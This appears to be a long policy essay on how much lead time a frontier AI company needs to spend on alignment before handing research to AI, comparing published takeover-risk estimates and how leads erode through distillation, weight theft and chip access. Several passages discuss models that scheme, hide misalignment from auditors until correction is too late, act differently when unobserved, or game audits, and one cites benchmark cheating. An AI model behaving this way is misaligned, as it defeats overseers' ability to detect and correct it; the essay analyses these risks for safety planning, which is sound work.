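The company stops increasing general capabilities when its models are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, if they were also aligned. Stopping earlier would mean less help from AI and less realistic systems to study. Going further would create systems that are harder to contain and more capable than the handoff requires. This reasoning assumes that the company can keep the risk fairly low until then. The stopping point may also be hard to recognise. One author's 80 percent interval for how many times faster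 AI research would be going by then was 5 to 100.

The pause is when the company spends most of its lead. Before the handoff it has to show three things:

- The models are not scheming, meaning that they are not deliberately misleading their testers in order to pursue other aims. Ordinary tests can't establish this, because a schemer would try to pass them. Researchers would study models that scheme or have similar faults, some of them built for the purpose, and hope that the lessons carry over.
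- The models can do the hardest parts of the job well, including open-ended research whose results are difficult to check. One proposed test is whether a model can rediscover ideas that it has never seen.
- The models follow instructions that come through the proper channels, and do not resist correction or oversight. This has to hold outside the situations they trained on, so the company keeps some tests out of training.

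The standard is high because these models would manage nearly everything afterwards, including the design of their successors. They need to be good enough that each generation makes the next more trustworthy and competent. Researchers may therefore spend much of the pause building tests, which, according to the roadmap, could be most of the difficulty.

Signs of scheming or slow progress on the tests are reasons to wait longer before deploying, while a rival close behind is a reason to deploy sooner. The company should not use up its whole lead, because the AI systems that take over the work will also need time to proceed safely.

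A company with a large lead can pause both before the usual stopping point and when it gets there. The roadmap describes this as unlikely under Plan C but allows for other changes of schedule. If China's progress comes mostly from stolen American models, slowing down early has little downside, and American companies might match the pace China could manage without those models. If researchers need more capable help and can safely contain stronger models, they might go past the usual stopping point before the handoff.

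If the company cannot show that a handoff is safe, it could stop and let competitors overtake it, put everything into safety, and offer the results to whoever goes first. The authors doubt that any chief executive would agree to this. They expect real companies to increase capabilities too quickly and never make a deliberate handoff. Instead, people would become too slow to follow what the AI systems are doing.

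If a lead is very short, saving most of it for one pause is reasonable, but this leaves little time for earlier problems. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at every stage to make sure the next stage's AI won't be catastrophic. If an earlier fault goes undetected, a company could reach the planned pause with models that are already untrustworthy.

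### A nine-month budget

Suppose that a company is nine months ahead. It keeps two months in reserve and spends the other seven, and during those seven months it raises safety's share of its research computing power from 20 to 80 percent. In months of the company's entire research compute, safety receives

without the shift: 0.20 × 7 = 1.4

with the shift: 0.80 × 7 = 5.6

Over the seven months, the shift gives safety researchers four times their usual computing power. The extra equals 4.2 months of the company's entire research compute. Without the shift, they would have only their usual compute during that time.

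This company has not stopped capability work, which still gets 20 percent instead of 80. If progress is proportional to compute, the company advances at a quarter of its old speed. Over seven months, a follower that keeps up the leader's old speed gains

7 × (1 − 0.25) = 5.25 months

The company would still be 3.75 months ahead. It could instead keep going for about 9.3 months before reaching its two-month reserve, which would give safety work about 7.5 months of research compute. It would have less time if a follower caught up faster by copying.

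Quadrupling the compute for safety research will not quadruple the results. If results grew with the square root of compute, for example, they would only double. The company would also need researchers to use the extra chips, and people moving over from capability work would need time to learn. A two-month reserve also leaves little margin for error, given how uncertain estimates of a lead are.

The starting share of 20 percent may be too high. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability R&D, 4 percent for other R&D, and most of the rest to serve customers. The 4 percent is about 6 percent of the company's research compute, and raising that share to 80 percent would multiply it nearly fourteenfold. The paper counts work that helps both safety and capabilities as capability work, so the true safety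 share of such a company could be higher.

### The cost of present safety demands

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2025 that the safety demands then under discussion would weaken the United States' position in a race with China by about 1 to 2 percent. The demands included publishing safety policies, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether models could help cause mass casualties. Debates about the race often treat such rules as if they would set the country back as much as a pause.

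He began with two non-profit testing groups, whose yearly budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. Training GPT-6, he guessed, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total nearer to 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and technology for locating chips. The tenfold American advantage in compute would then become

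10 × 0.98 = 9.8

The loss is three to six days at his rate of one to two years for a tenfold advantage, assuming lead time grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio.

The estimate rests on guesses about budgets and a few conversations, but even if it were several times too low, the loss would still be small. The estimate doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown. If every leading American company followed the nine-month budget, their compute for capability research would fall by three quarters, and a tenfold advantage over China in that compute would shrink to 2.5-fold while the shift lasted. Alexander accepted that stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially. He also thought some safety rules could help the United States in the race, for instance by making data centres harder to spy on.

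### Whether the time would go to safety

Companies might waste the extra time or use it for more capability work. They already employ many capable people and assign only a small share of them to alignment. A company that divides its human-level AI systems the same way will use most of them to build stronger AI. As Karnofsky worries, a company with a rival a few months behind can also keep putting off caution until its systems are dangerous.

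A company could also relabel capabilities research as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, which would make it hard for a regulator to tell them apart. Even if a company honestly moves compute away from capabilities, that compute may not go to safety. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company that slows down, capability R&D falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, but other R&D rises only from 4 to 11 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which maintains revenue and slows the race but does not itself make the next model safer.

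One reply is that safety's share need not grow. If alignment keeps getting 5 percent of a company's labour, far more alignment work will still get done once AI systems supply that labour. Shortages of computing power may also hold back capability research more than safety research. The roadmap's formula weakens this reply because it shows safety research gaining less from AI labour, but the formula describes labour, not final progress. A fixed share might be enough if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, but nobody can assume that in advance.

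Outsiders can check how a company spends its lead time. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute, so that any capability advance hidden there would benefit competitors too. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how they divide their compute and independent auditors to verify the figures. Such checks could show that a company had moved its chips to safety work, but not that the work was good. A company that planned a pause could help outsiders judge the work by publishing beforehand which tests it would run and which results would make it wait longer.

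## Estimates of how long a lead is needed

Nobody has aligned an AI system that surpasses people in every field, so the published estimates of how long it takes are judgements, not based on any record. Many come from people who worked together on the AI Futures Project's scenarios. The lead needed also depends on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a lead that cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to 40 percent would be well worth having, even though hardly anyone would consider the remaining risk safe.

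### Greenblatt's plans

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described five plans, A to E, each with less political will and less time for safety work than the one before. Plan A allows about ten years and Plan B one to three years. Plan C allows two to nine months and ends in a quick and possibly "janky" handoff to AI systems. Plan D has almost no lead time, and under Plan E hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, with the other plans in between. After weighing how likely each plan was, he concluded that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D.

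In early 2026, commenting on an essay by Amodei, Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover at around 20 percent if Anthropic led by three months, a lead he thought optimistic for the company. He thought the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety, but he did not expect that to happen. His overall estimate of the chance of a takeover was about 40 percent.

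*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, gives Greenblatt's later risk estimates as about 20 percent for Plan C and 45 percent for Plan D. In that version, Plan C means the leading company slows down by at least a month. Greenblatt therefore thinks the risk is less than half as high when the company is willing to spend some of its lead.

### A faster and a slower transition

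In August 2026 the AI Futures Project supposed, "for the sake of example", that at full speed AI would take 1.5 years to get from the Automated Coder milestone to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this example, a transition at that speed would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If regulators limited the risk each company could run, the chance might fall to around 40 percent, with the United States still ahead of China.

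The group converted the 40 percent into a limit of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three leading companies. That works for a transition of about 17 months:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40

By the same method, a 75 percent risk over 18 months is about 2.5 percent per company per month. (This treats the risk as even over time and independent between companies. The group expects less of it early on and more later.)

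A lead lowers the risk only if developers use it to make their systems safer. Suppose a delay stretched the transition from 18 months to 30 and each company's monthly risk stayed at its full-speed rate of 2.5 percent. The total risk would rise to about 90 percent, because there would be more months in which something could go wrong. Keeping the total to 40 percent would require each company to cut its monthly risk below 0.6 percent. This calculation overstates the risk of delay if most of the danger comes from increases in capability, since a pause adds months without adding capability.

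The AI Futures Project admits that even a risk of 1 percent a month is enormously high. The American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that rate, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. The group's number is this high because it is considering what the United States could achieve alone. It thinks that pacing within one country can gain a year or so at most, whereas international agreements could provide years and possibly decades.

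### Plans C and D compared

Lifland compared the plans in a supplement to *AI 2040*. Hamamoto reports Lifland's median figures, which assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029.

Under Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety. Lifland expects about a year between the Automated Coder and AI capable of taking over, with a 75 percent chance of a takeover. Under Plan C, he expects the transition to take about 1.1 years and puts the risk at 60 percent. He expects Plan C+, a variant that adds domestic regulation, to lengthen the transition to about 1.5 years and lower the risk to 55 percent.

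Moving from Plan D to Plan C adds about a month and removes 15 percentage points of risk, while moving from C to C+ adds about five months and removes only 5 points. One month is unlikely to make that much difference by itself. A company willing to give up part of its lead is probably also more careful in other ways, which must account for some of the 15 points.

Plan A's transition lasts about six years, compared with one under Plan D, but safety research also gets a million researcher-years instead of 200 and about 200,000 times as much computing power. Lifland puts the risk under Plan A at 28 percent. He is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

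The six people who wrote the scenario had much the same information, but they disagree sharply about the chance of a takeover under Plan C. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, put it at roughly 70 percent. Lifland and Romeo Dean say about 50 percent, Brendan Halstead about a third, and Greenblatt about 20 percent.

### Estimates of time alone

Other writers give a length of time but no probability. Amodei's figure, from September 2026, is an "extra year or two". In 2024, Aschenbrenner gave six months as an example of how long a country with a two-year lead could delay, but he did not work out how long alignment would take.

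Yudkowsky's 2017 rule of at least 50 percent more time or two years more, whichever is less, is closer to an estimate of the lead needed. For the 1.5-year transition in the AI Futures Project's example, the rule gives at least nine months, the top of Greenblatt's range for Plan C.

In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says three months is nowhere near enough and the safety work will probably take more than a year. He is not sure that even a decade would be enough.

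### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Time | What the time measures | Chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | About 10 years | Time for safety work, Plan A | 7% |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | 3 months | Anthropic's lead | About 20% |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | 2–3 years | A lead spent well on safety | Substantially lower |
| Greenblatt, July 2026, from Hamamoto | At least 1 month | The leading company's slowdown, Plan C | About 20% |
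| Greenblatt, July 2026, from Hamamoto | Almost none | The leading company's slowdown, Plan D | 45% |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | None | Delay, full-speed transition | 75% |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Up to about a year | Delay that keeps the US ahead of China | About 40% |
| Lifland, July 2026, from Hamamoto | None | Delay, Plan D | 75% |
| Lifland, July 2026, from Hamamoto | About 1 month | Delay compared with Plan D, Plan C | 60% |
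| Lifland, July 2026, from Hamamoto | About 6 months | Delay compared with Plan D, Plan C+ | 55% |
| Lifland, July 2026, from Hamamoto | 1–2 years | Delay compared with Plan D, Plan B | 50% |
| Lifland, July 2026, from Hamamoto | About 5 years | Delay compared with Plan D, Plan A | 28% |
| Amodei, September 2026 | 1–2 years | Extra time before critical capabilities | No figure |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 6 months | Delay paid for by a two-year national lead | No figure |

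The percentages can't be meaningfully averaged, even across estimates with similar lengths of time, because they start from different baselines. Greenblatt puts the risk under Plan D at 45 percent and Lifland puts it at 75 percent, so they reach very different totals for the same slowdown. Their baselines differ because they have different beliefs about how hard alignment is.

The estimates also rest on different assumptions about how well developers use the time. The AI Futures Project assumes a working system of risk limits for its 40 percent estimate, whereas Lifland's 55 percent for Plan C+ is a median that includes clumsy attempts. The estimates do not all refer to the same event, either. Kokotajlo puts the chance of "total catastrophe" under Plan A at roughly 15 percent, while he and four co-authors put the chance of a misaligned takeover under the same plan at 19 to 30 percent. His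 figure for total catastrophe may be lower because some takeovers would fall short of it.

### Easy, middling and very hard alignment

A simple curve shows how the value of a lead depends on the difficulty of the problem. Let m be the number of months of late-stage safety work that would give developers an even chance of success. Suppose that they fit in three months of such work even while racing, and that spending a lead adds t months more. One curve with a sensible shape is

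risk = 1 / (1 + ((t + 3) / m)²)

In the table below, m is 1 month for an easy problem, 9 months for a middling one and 120 months for a very hard one. These values are only illustrative.

| Months of lead spent | Easy | Middling | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 3% | 69% | Over 99% |
| 6 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 12 | Under 1% | 26% | 98% |
| 24 | Under 1% | 10% | 95% |

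A twelve-month lead removes about 10 points of risk if alignment is easy, because the risk is low to begin with. If alignment is very hard, the lead removes less than 2 points, because a year covers only a small part of the work needed. If the difficulty is in between, it removes 64 points, 40 in the first six months and 24 in the next six.

Nobody knows which case is real, so a person's overall estimate is a weighted average of the three columns. An optimist might give 60 percent to the easy case, 30 percent to the middling one and 10 percent to the very hard one, while a pessimist might give them 10, 30 and 60 percent. A six-month lead lowers the optimist's risk estimate from 43 to 26 percent and the pessimist's from 88 to 75 percent. They disagree greatly about the danger, but the lead lowers their estimates by similar amounts, 17 and 13 percentage points, because they give the middling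 case the same weight.

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, are about 50 points apart on the risk under Plan C, but they seem to agree that it is 20 to 25 points lower than the risk from racing. Greenblatt's estimate falls from 45 percent under Plan D to 20 percent under Plan C, and Kokotajlo's falls from 90 to roughly 70 percent. The comparison is rough, since the two sets of figures may not rest on the same assumptions. Their disagreement matters much less for whether a company should spend its lead than for whether it should go ahead once the lead has run out.

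### The case that no feasible lead is enough

Kokotajlo wants more than a year mainly because a capable AI may conceal its misalignment until it no longer has to. Developers would then lack the quick feedback that lets engineers fix most technologies by trial and error.

He also expects delays to add up. Developers may go through several new kinds of AI system on the way to superintelligence, with several training runs for each, and may have to stop and start again more than once. Safety features will also take time. He thinks it would be historically strange to solve such a deep problem in three months.

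Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short if only people did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could finish it in a few years. But developers would first have to build AI researchers they can trust, and a company's lead would have to include the time that takes.

Lifland doubts that an extra year or two would be enough. If he is right, even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could attain would be too short. Some supporters of a worldwide halt think the necessary research could take decades. The AI Futures Project says that whoever wins the race will probably not have much of a lead and probably will not slow down alone.

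Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends preparing to spend a short lead anyway. He argues that if nobody can stop the race, two or six months is all the time a careful company will have, and it can use that time well or badly. He does not claim that this would be enough. He would work as hard as possible for a global pause and keep this "dangerous plan" as a backup. His argument is a good reply to the claim that a short lead is worthless, since even the pessimist above gains 13 points from six months, but it does not show that the resulting system would be safe to deploy.

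A much longer delay has its own risks. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander worries that an international agreement would collapse before researchers had finished. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country might also hide some of its chips, and better algorithms could eventually let people train dangerous AI on modest hardware. He therefore wants the work to take a decade or two, not fifty years.

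Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a related criticism. Plan A pauses software progress around 2030 while the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement broke down, AI could then improve much faster than it would have without the pause, leaving developers less time to react. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes destroying the newer computing power if the agreement fails. Risk could therefore start rising again once a delay lasts several years, and how soon it did would depend on how stable the agreement was.

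### The case that ordinary testing is enough

Some developers hope to make AI safe by repeatedly testing it and fixing what they find. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes one such procedure, in which researchers audit a model during training, using several methods in parallel. If they see signs of misalignment, they quickly look for an approximate cause, rewind the later stage of training as far as necessary, and try again using what they learned. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable.

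Auditing and retraining a model repeatedly before deployment requires some lead time, but perhaps not much. If each round took six weeks, a six-month lead would allow about four. That could be plenty if misalignment usually leaves signs that at least one audit detects, and if the repairs last.

Further rounds of auditing and retraining can catch faults that the audits sometimes miss, but not faults that they always miss. Using several audit methods makes it less likely that a fault escapes them all, unless the methods share a blind spot, such as behaviour that appears only when a model has strong evidence that it is unobserved. Repeated retraining can also favour models that are good at passing audits. The procedure is probably good enough for today's models, most of whose faults show up in use. For models that could hide a fault until it was too late to correct, success in earlier rounds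 is weaker evidence that the procedure works.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

Several kinds of evidence could show whether the problem is closer to the easy case or the very hard one:

- How often auditors find hidden faults. One team can train a model to have a secret aim and to conceal it, and other teams can try to discover the aim without being told what it is. If they nearly always succeed within weeks, a short lead looks more useful. If they often fail, and more time does not help, the very hard case becomes more likely.
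- How long repairs take. Companies could publish the time between finding a serious alignment fault and having a fix that survives new tests, along with the number of failed attempts. Estimates in months could then rest on actual repairs.
- Whether repairs carry over to more capable models. If the same faults return in every generation, developers will need time at each stage and cannot save it all for one late pause.
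- How much AI speeds up safety research, especially work whose results are hard to check. Kokotajlo's hope of finishing in a few years depends on this.
- How fast the transition is. If AI took three years to get from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts, instead of 1.5, developers would have another year and a half without anyone spending a lead.

Most existing comparisons of lead lengths also vary the safety budget or the government's role, so it is hard to tell how much one more month reduces the risk. Forecasters could isolate that effect by estimating the risk for one company at several lead lengths, such as three, twelve and twenty-four months, while holding everything else constant.

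## How a lead shrinks and what can preserve it

Followers can catch up in several ways, and how long a leader can spend on safety depends partly on which of these ways it can block.

### Distillation

A developer can distil a rival's stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the useful answers. The developer can also ask the rival's model to grade its own model's attempts, then train on the best ones. This saves much of the computing power that the leader spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds.

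In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a very small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from under 1 percent to 52 to 55 percent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3 percent. The advantage of worked solutions was smaller on the harder MATH test, where the model scored 12 to 16 percent with them and 11 percent with final answers alone. Companies can show users a summary instead of the full reasoning, but in these experiments the small model still learned something from summaries.

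In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop, the agencies said the companies had used billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since 2024, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Their advisory lists the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

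Anthropic has published counts of alleged distillation exchanges with its Claude models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the total at 44.8 million or more exchanges by four Chinese companies, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million of them, over about six weeks, to operators linked to Alibaba. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. SCSP treats all these figures as allegations by Anthropic.

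American companies restrict access from China, but developers there can get round this through "transfer stations", proxy services that hide who is asking. The companies have responded by slowing down suspicious accounts and disrupting the proxy networks. IFP wants Congress to protect companies from competition law when they share information about such accounts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes technical defences as at an early stage and warns that, in related fields, defences that worked against fixed attacks later failed against attackers who adapted. The basic difficulty is that distillers and paying customers both want good answers.

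### How much of the gap distillation explains

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, cites a US official who said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

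The independent researcher Gavin Leech offered a rough breakdown of why Moonshot's Kimi K3 had made such large gains on benchmarks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, reproduced it:

| Leech's explanation | Share of the gains |
|---|---|
| Tuning for benchmarks | 25% |
| Tuning for common uses, and shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting flaws in the scoring | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
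| Underlying ability that carries over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |
| Innovations that leading Western models did not already have | 10% |

Of the 15 points Leech assigned to distillation, only 3 are for imitating Claude's outputs. Another 5 are for training data that Moonshot made itself and had stronger models grade, and 7 are for generating many answers and keeping those that stronger models preferred. All of these are guesses about one model's outsized gains, so they do not mean that distillation accounts for 15 percent of China's progress.

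Interconnects' *Kimi K3* also concludes that distillation from American models contributed relatively little at most. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House before joining OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain away the model's performance. His view is more persuasive because OpenAI has an interest in the opposite conclusion.

IFP, on the other hand, cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation would add about seven months to the US lead, which it puts at about eight months. That estimate could be correct even if Leech is right about Kimi K3, because distillation may also have helped the earlier models that Moonshot built on. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation. The number of exchanges can't either, because it measures how hard companies tried, not how much they learned. The best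 test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, which the Chinese companies could do but outsiders can't. Based on the public evidence, distillation is probably an important cause of the narrow gap, but calling it the main one is hard to justify.

Copying may also work better for test scores than for the skills that worry safety researchers most. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that imitation is known to work much less well on long tasks, even where it brings benchmark scores close to the original model's. This fits AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was further behind in long simulated cyberattacks than in short tasks. Some early testers also found Kimi K3 surprisingly weak at cybersecurity given how well it codes. One suggested explanation is that American models refuse such tasks, so there is less to copy. If so, safeguards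 against misuse also slow the spread of dangerous skills, but Moonshot may instead have left cyber tasks out of its training.

### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without training anything. IFP judges that well-resourced state attackers can already steal weights and that AI companies can't currently stop them, though this judgement is not a count of actual thefts.

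The research organisation RAND has written guidelines for data centres at the top two levels of its five-level security scale. It estimates that a proof-of-concept facility for running models securely would cost $37 million to $50 million, and an enterprise-scale one $277 million to $345 million. Both are small sums compared with the tens of billions that Alexander guessed GPT-6 would cost to train. But a leading company would have to secure far more than one facility, because it also trains models, runs experiments and serves customers. IFP says no commercial AI data centre is close to the top level.

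### Algorithms, staff and publication

A follower that steals algorithms must still train its own model, but every later training run needs less computing power. IFP says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a follower that learned a year's worth of the leader's unpublished methods could make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power.

Algorithms are harder to guard than weights because researchers remember them. A new employee knows what worked at their last company and, just as usefully, what failed. There is little evidence of how much such hiring shrinks a lead. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, but that case concerns alleged theft, not ordinary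 hiring. Hiring probably matters more between American companies, many of which are in California, where non-compete clauses are generally void. A company can limit how many employees know its most valuable methods, though this also slows its own research.

Publishing a method gives it to everyone at once, and releasing a model's weights gives away the model too. Both American and Chinese developers benefit from this. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models. A new competitor can start from the best open-weight model, so a leader can't count on a larger lead over newcomers than it has over that model.

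A leader can keep its own weights and methods secret, but it can't stop others from publishing theirs. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that Chinese companies do so because wide adoption increases their influence even when they lack the hardware to serve every user themselves. US chip controls have made that shortage worse, so they may encourage the release of weights.

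Secrecy can also conflict with accountability. The AI Futures Project recognises that companies required to publish their safety code might avoid using their best algorithms in safety research for fear of leaking them. The research would then be less relevant to the systems it was meant to make safe.

### Chips

Chips determine how many experiments a follower can run and how large a model it can train. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but have only ten times as much available. It blames four routes by which China gets chips or the use of them:

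- The US government has approved sales of some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200.
- Smugglers bring in restricted ones. Anthropic cites a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- Foundries such as TSMC may make chips for companies in third countries that are fronts for Chinese buyers, because the US does not enforce its rules against this.
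- Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Renting chips was legal because export law covered their sale but not remote access to them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict remote access, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported. The rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule is too recent to have had a measurable effect on models.

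In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei explained why chip controls suit a strategy of spending a lead. A country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back, but accelerating leaves it less time to be careful. He expected some smuggling and thought controls could not stop tens of thousands of chips from reaching China but could stop a million.

Chip controls also make distillation less effective. A small model learns less from a much larger teacher, so a company that can't train large models gets less out of the answers it collects.

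### Independent discovery

Followers discover some of what they learn for themselves. This is easier for them than it was for the leader, because they know that the goal is achievable and roughly which direction to take. scaling01 gives this advantage as one possible reason why Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. Chinese companies also have their own ideas. Moonshot says that new design and training methods made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor.

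A leader can disclose less about how its models work, but it can't hide what they can do once it sells them. Limited computing power somewhat slows independent discovery by rivals, because they can run fewer experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

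### Catch-up time

If the leader stops, its followers have nothing new to copy and will probably slow down. Let L be the gap in months of normal progress, and v the followers' speed without a leader to copy, as a share of their normal speed. They then reach the leader's level after

P = L / v

months, which is the longest the leader can pause without losing first place. The AI Futures Project's figures for China, a gap of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year, imply a v between

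4 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.33 and 8 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.67

or about one half. The longest possible pause, in months, is quite sensitive to v:

| Gap (L) | v = 1 | v = 2/3 | v = 1/2 | v = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 8 months | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |

A leader that slows down without stopping benefits too. Suppose that it runs at a share u of its normal speed, and that the part of the followers' progress that depends on copying slows in proportion. Their speed is then v + (1 − v)u, and the gap shrinks each month by

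v + (1 − v)u − u = v(1 − u)

When v and u are both one half, a six-month lead lasts 24 months, compared with 12 if followers kept up their full speed. The company with the nine-month budget would give up about 2.6 months of its lead over seven months, instead of 5.25.

mtslive, in *America First*, considers what would follow if Chinese progress depended almost entirely on American progress. In terms of the formula, v would be close to zero, and American companies could slow the whole world's AI without a treaty. mtslive admits that this is speculation and that Chinese teams have pioneered techniques that American companies now use. But there are other reasons to expect a v well below 1. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who themselves used OpenAI's o1 to help train a Chinese model, warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.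 thezvi expects that a change from following to leading would be difficult and expensive for China, and would take a while even if the United States paused.

v is unlikely to stay constant during a pause. Followers can go on distilling the leader's existing models, so they may hardly slow down until they get close to its level. A leader that pauses but keeps selling its best model therefore gets less time than the formula suggests. Governments could also respond to a pause by spending more in the hope of overtaking. And the figure of one half is for China as a whole. The leading American companies all do frontier research of their own, so for them v is probably close to 1, and a pause can last no longer than the lead itself.

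### Theft and the case for pausing to improve security

If a rival steals the leader's best weights, L falls to zero, whatever v is. The lead could grow again, since the thief may have fewer chips for training the next model, but the leader would no longer have time to pause. A leader that has not noticed the theft could begin a year-long pause when its rival already has the same model.

This is why the AI Futures Project thinks a pause to improve security might leave the United States further ahead. Suppose that a company is six months ahead, that v is one half, and that it stops for four months to secure its weights. The pause costs two months of lead and leaves four. If the chance of theft is p without the pause and q with it, the company can expect a larger lead from pausing when

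4(1 − q) > 6(1 − p)

If better security reduces the chance of theft to 10 percent, pausing is worthwhile when the chance would otherwise be above 40 percent. IFP's view that companies can't stop a determined state suggests the chance could well be above 40 percent for a model valuable enough to be a priority. The calculation assumes four months is enough to improve security substantially, which is optimistic for a company starting far below the highest security levels. It also leaves out the safety research the company could do during the pause, which is another reason to pause.

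### How automated AI research changes a lead

Suppose two developers normally advance at the same speed, six months apart, and the leader builds AI that makes its research five times as fast. The follower, still at normal speed, takes six months to build equally capable AI. In that time the leader makes 30 months' worth of normal progress, so the gap in capability becomes five times as large. The follower then speeds up fivefold as well, and the gap stops growing. If the speed-up keeps increasing as the AI improves, the gap keeps growing.

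The leader still can't pause for 30 months. At five times normal speed, the follower needs only six months to catch up, or twelve if v is one half. Automated research can therefore produce a very large lead in capability without giving the leader any more time for safety. A leader that converted its lead into months at the old rate of progress would badly overestimate how long it could pause.

Followers could also close the gap faster. They can use the leader's public models for their own research, and Anthropic says Chinese companies already do. A stolen model that could do AI research would help the thief train the next one. Some rules for slowing down could also help followers catch up. One AI Futures Project proposal would let American companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, although they could sell newer ones. Foreign competitors could then use the newer models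 for research before the American companies could, unless those companies restricted access.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. IFP reports an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which the company's models achieved a 97 percent improvement, against 23 percent for two human researchers, over five to seven days. It also cites a simple forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will be able to do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. But in August 2026 Epoch's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in general capabilities, and shortages of computing power or diminishing returns could limit the speed-up.

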